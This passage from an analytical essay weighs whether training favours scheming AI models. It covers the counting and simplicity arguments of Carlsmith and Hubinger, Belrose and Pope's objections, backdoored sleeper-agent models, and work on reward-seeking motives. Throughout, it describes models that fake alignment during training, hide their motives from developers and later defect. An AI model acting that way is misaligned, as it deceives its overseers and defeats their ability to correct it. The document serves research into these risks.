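Carlsmith also considers an argument from simplicity. If almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, training can select the simplest one, whereas the other kinds of network need particular goals that may be complex. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many of the network's parameters an algorithm uses, because the length of an equivalent program depends on the programming language, and defining "simple" as "probable" would make the argument circular.

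Carlsmith estimates the advantage by imagining a network with a trillion parameters that uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That is a million parameters per concept, so a schemer with a very simple goal would save at most about a millionth of the network. The real saving should be much smaller, because a schemer has to represent honesty and reward anyway to behave well in training. It saves parameters only on specifying which concept is its goal. If the network has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

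Whether 50 parameters is a small advantage depends on why training favors simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a simpler goal leaves more parameters free for earning reward, in which case saving 50 out of a trillion makes practically no difference. But if each extra bit halves a network's probability, as in the universal prior, a network that is 50 bits simpler is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable. Wurgaft and colleagues had to weaken that prior to match small transformers, which they did by raising description length to a power β. With β at 0.5 and a total description of a trillion bits, 50 bits would change the odds by only about 0.002%.

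However, a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, which takes extra computation and perhaps extra parameters. If this reasoning adds more than 50 bits to the program, about six characters of text, scheming is no longer the simpler option. Carlsmith considers the extra computation a key source of hope, since it could lead training to favor a non-schemer.

If training selected strongly for simplicity, it would also produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps "maximize hydrogen", even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions. Concepts that matter in training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would also make it easier for the model to adopt the developers' goal or the reward itself as its goal.

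### Hubinger's version

Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training favors scheming whether or not the result depends on the path training takes. Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough to require a full understanding of what the developers want, and compares three networks that all behave perfectly. One has the developers' goal written into its weights. Another has a pointer to whatever the developers want. The schemer has some long-term goal and works out that it should cooperate for now.

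For the case where all paths lead to the same simple solution, Hubinger treats each network as a model of the world, a search procedure and a goal. All three networks need much the same world model and search procedure, so only their goals differ in length. A more complex training goal makes the first two networks longer but not the schemer, so beyond some level of complexity the schemer is the simplest. Hubinger argues that the schemer's extra reasoning takes computation but no extra weights, because its existing search procedure can do that reasoning. Carlsmith disagrees mainly on this point, because he thinks the extra reasoning might need its own weights.

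Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed would count against schemers, but doubts that it will help much. In some translation models, the smallest that could fit the training data did worst on new data, so developers who selected for speed would get worse models. This evidence is indirect, since a model's parameter count doesn't measure how many reasoning steps it takes.

If the path matters, the argument starts from early training, when a network has rough stand-ins for the developers' goal. Extending one of them into a long-term goal takes few steps and gives the network a reason to use everything it knows about the developers' wishes to earn reward. Correcting the stand-ins takes many steps, each with a smaller gain. Hubinger's best guess is that training favors scheming whether or not the path matters, but by an unknown amount. An advantage of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while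 one of 10,000 bits might require fundamentally different training.

### Would the same count predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would also show that networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems of adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Almost all of them give wrong answers to the other problems, yet real networks do generalize. Networks can represent functions that generalize badly. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

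Belrose and Pope attribute the argument's flaw to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability when there is no known reason to favor any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", any event is 50% likely.

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger agrees that counting functions doesn't work, and counts programs instead. A program that stores the 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits, while the Python code `lambda a,b:a+b` takes 112. Random programs that fit the data are therefore far more likely to add than to memorize, so this count predicts generalization. But a schemer works out its answers just as an honest network does, so it needs no table of them. Hubinger even considers the absence of overfitting a reason to expect scheming, since it suggests that training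 finds short strategies that explain a lot of data.

Hubinger's calculation can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the developers' goal takes 40 bits. A scheming goal takes 20 bits to say "pursue the following in the long term" and 30 more to say what. Any particular scheming goal is then 1,024 times less likely than the developers' goal. But all 2^30 ways of filling in the last 30 bits lead to scheming, so schemers together have probability 2^−20, against 2^−40 for the developers' goal. (Hubinger expects that even a single scheming goal could be simpler than the developers' goal, but the count doesn't require this.)

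Here is what happens to the odds if we change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Odds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 million to 1 for scheming |
| Compare only the simplest goal of each kind | 1,024 to 1 against |
| The network already has a concept of the developers' goal, so pointing to it takes 15 bits | 32 to 1 against |
| Scheming takes 35 bits of extra program | 33,000 to 1 against |
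| A million other non-scheming goals of 40 bits also earn full reward | about even |

None of these changes is extreme. The talk itself compares only the simplest goal of each kind, as an approximation, and the 15-bit pointer follows Carlsmith's point that every network needs the concept anyway. The prediction about addition is much more secure, because its advantage of about 14,000 bits would survive a switch between languages that differ by a few hundred bits, while an advantage of 20 or 50 bits would not. Belrose and Pope refute the version of the argument that counts functions, and Hubinger is right that counting programs avoids their objection. But although counting programs successfully predicts generalization, this does not show that it is accurate enough to predict scheming.

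### Which prior is indifferent?

Belrose replied that Hubinger's prior isn't indifferent either. No one can give equal probability to infinitely many bit strings of unlimited length, and giving exponentially more probability to short programs is a substantive assumption about which programs are likely. Hubinger answered that the only assumption is that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from it. Both descriptions are accurate, because equal probabilities for bits give unequal probabilities for programs. Whether a prior is "indifferent" therefore depends on what the probabilities are assigned to.

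The choice of machine also remains open. Hubinger would choose one whose prior matches how well real networks generalize, but many machines could pass that test and still assign different probabilities to scheming. Belrose objected more broadly that training doesn't search over programs at all, since it adjusts the weights of a fixed-size network. Counting settings of the actual weights, each in proportion to its probability at initialization, would avoid both problems. This gives the function prior, which nobody has measured for motives in a large network.

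Carlsmith's reply defends the hazy counting argument with an example. If one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it seems reasonable to spread suspicion widely, even though nobody designed the case to be random. Carlsmith asks what Belrose and Pope would use instead of the principle of indifference, and suggests that direct evidence about what training favors would be more useful than a debate about the principle. Such evidence could quickly outweigh the counting argument. Networks generalize well, which shows that training favors some solutions over others, but someone still has to show that it disfavors schemers.

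Another exchange in the comments concerns the coin game, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to make the agent seek it. One commenter argued that countless strange goals also fit those levels, but the agent learned the intended one. The reply was that a schemer would pass any such test whatever its goal, because giving the right answers is the best way to pursue that goal. The coin-game agents were far too simple to scheme. The reply seems right, and it means that more varied training data cannot by itself rule out scheming in a capable network.

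### What each argument leaves open

The arguments differ in how many of their assumptions they state:

| Argument | What it compares | Language | Prior | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, strict count | goals | none named | equal for each goal | a random draw |
| Carlsmith, hazy count | goals, loosely | none named | left open | left open |
| Carlsmith, simplicity | parameters needed for a goal | the network's parameters | left open | path ignored |
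| Hubinger, simplicity | programs | a universal machine, not specified | halves with each bit | path ignored |
| Hubinger, paths | training steps and their gains | not needed | not needed | path decides |

No row specifies an architecture in enough detail to calculate a function prior. Carlsmith gives a size of a trillion parameters, but size alone doesn't determine which functions are simple for a network.

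Researchers also dispute whether goals are the right thing to count. Belrose and Pope think that a network learns many context-dependent habits, and that a "goal" is only a convenient description of some of them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, there may be no fact about how many goals lead to scheming. Carlsmith's arguments apply only to networks that pursue goals, so an estimate of how likely scheming is must separately include the probability that a network pursues goals.

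A stronger preference for simplicity affects the two kinds of argument in opposite ways. In Carlsmith's simplicity argument, it makes scheming more likely because the simplest scheming goal is shorter than its rivals. In the invented example of Hubinger's count, it makes scheming less likely because each scheming goal is longer than the developers' goal, and scheming is favored only because there are more scheming goals. Someone who uses both arguments can't treat them as independent support without checking that both hold at the same strength of preference.

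The arguments also leave out the initialization that matters most in practice, a pretrained language model. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model that has been trained to predict huge amounts of text, so they start with a network that has already learned many human concepts and habits, not with random weights. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic is unsure whether later training also creates goals of its own, and whether the account will still hold as that training becomes more intensive.

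### Arguments that training disfavors scheming

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* puts it below 1%. Arguments for such low numbers need the same scrutiny as the argument that training favors scheming.

Belrose and Pope's first reason is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. This claim about architecture is weaker for models that write out intermediate steps, because they can reason for much longer than one pass through their layers allows.

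They also argue that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. But Teney and colleagues found that the strength of this preference depends on the activation function and other components. How abrupt a change is also depends on the variables used to describe the input. A schemer's behavior is abrupt as a function of the words it reads, but may be smooth as a function of its estimated chance of getting away with something. Language models already learn abrupt changes of the first kind, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer.

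Hubinger's evidence on the other side has a similar limit. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, researchers trained language models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic in the comments objected that the experiments show how hard it is to remove a behavior that researchers put there, not whether training would produce it. Hubinger accepted that the models had not developed deception naturally, but still considered the results strong evidence that training won't simply remove it.

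A simplicity argument can also favor a goal other than scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that doesn't require reasoning about how reward serves some further purpose. If so, reward-seekers could have most of a schemer's simplicity without needing that extra reasoning. That would make scheming less likely without making the developers' intended goal more likely.

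### Which motives training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motives lead to behavior that training reinforces. They draw a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and on the score from another model. Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this graph:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to keeping their influence after training.
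- Schemers want something that their influence will later help them get.
- Kludges combine many narrower motives that together produce the best-rewarded behavior.

The motives that developers intend usually do slightly worse in training than schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges, because rewards are imperfect and sometimes favor disobeying instructions. Selection can't separate those three kinds, so the outcome depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. A counting argument favors schemers over fitness-seekers, while a prior for speed favors fitness-seekers over schemers and may favor kludges over both. The outcome also depends on the pretrained model's habits, since training can't reinforce behavior that the model never tries.

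This is a conceptual model with no measurements, but it shows how one assumption changes the result. If developers also test a model and retrain it when they dislike its behavior, pure reward-seekers no longer do best, because they may reveal their motives. For example, developers could credibly offer high reward for a harmful action. A reward-seeker would take the offer, while a network that wanted to keep its influence would refuse in order to hide its motives. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

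Experiments can separate some of these motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents in which the grader, the system that assigns reward, wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Changing only the models' beliefs about the grader would have left their motives unclear. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it may want to please the grader, or it may assume that users like the style too.

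They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, which is direct evidence that training can shift a model's motives toward reward. The comparison varied the beliefs and the amount of training but used only one training run, so it can't show how much the shift depends on the random seed, the architecture or the choice of tasks.

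The result also provides little evidence about scheming in particular, because a schemer that believed it was in training would side with the grader too, to protect its long-term goal. The finding is evidence against the intended motives, but its Bayes factor between reward-seeking and scheming may be close to 1.

Which motive training favors may also depend on how varied the training tasks are. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that when a model has no habit tailored to an environment but knows what would be rewarded there, training strengthens motives that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can get 1,000. With 100 environments, the narrow habit gets 10. If the argument is right, variety counts against kludges, but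 it doesn't decide between reward-seekers and schemers, because scheming is also a general strategy.

### What a reversible argument supports

When defensible assumptions give opposite answers, averaging over them can produce a probability that mostly reflects the range the analyst chose. Suppose an analyst considers every advantage for scheming between −50 and +50 bits equally plausible, where negative numbers count against scheming. The average probability of scheming is then 50%. If the range is −50 to +20, the average is 29%, and if it is −200 to +20, the average is 9%. Similarly, the Bayes factor in the test of a mean reflected the width of the prior.

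The strength of an argument that training favors scheming depends on how much more often it would reach that conclusion if training produces schemers than if it doesn't. If the conclusion depends mainly on assumptions that nobody has checked against real networks, the argument would reach it about equally often either way, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. The argument should then barely change anyone's estimate of the chance of scheming, whether they had put it at 5% or 40% for other reasons.

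This rules out confidently dismissing scheming as well as confidently expecting it. A probability of 0.1% requires near certainty about the assumptions behind it. If there is even a 2% chance that the correct prior and training process strongly favor scheming, the overall probability is already about 2%. Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting removes one reason to expect scheming, but an estimate as low as 0.1% also requires positive evidence that training avoids it. Their arguments from depth and smoothness depend on assumptions of their own.
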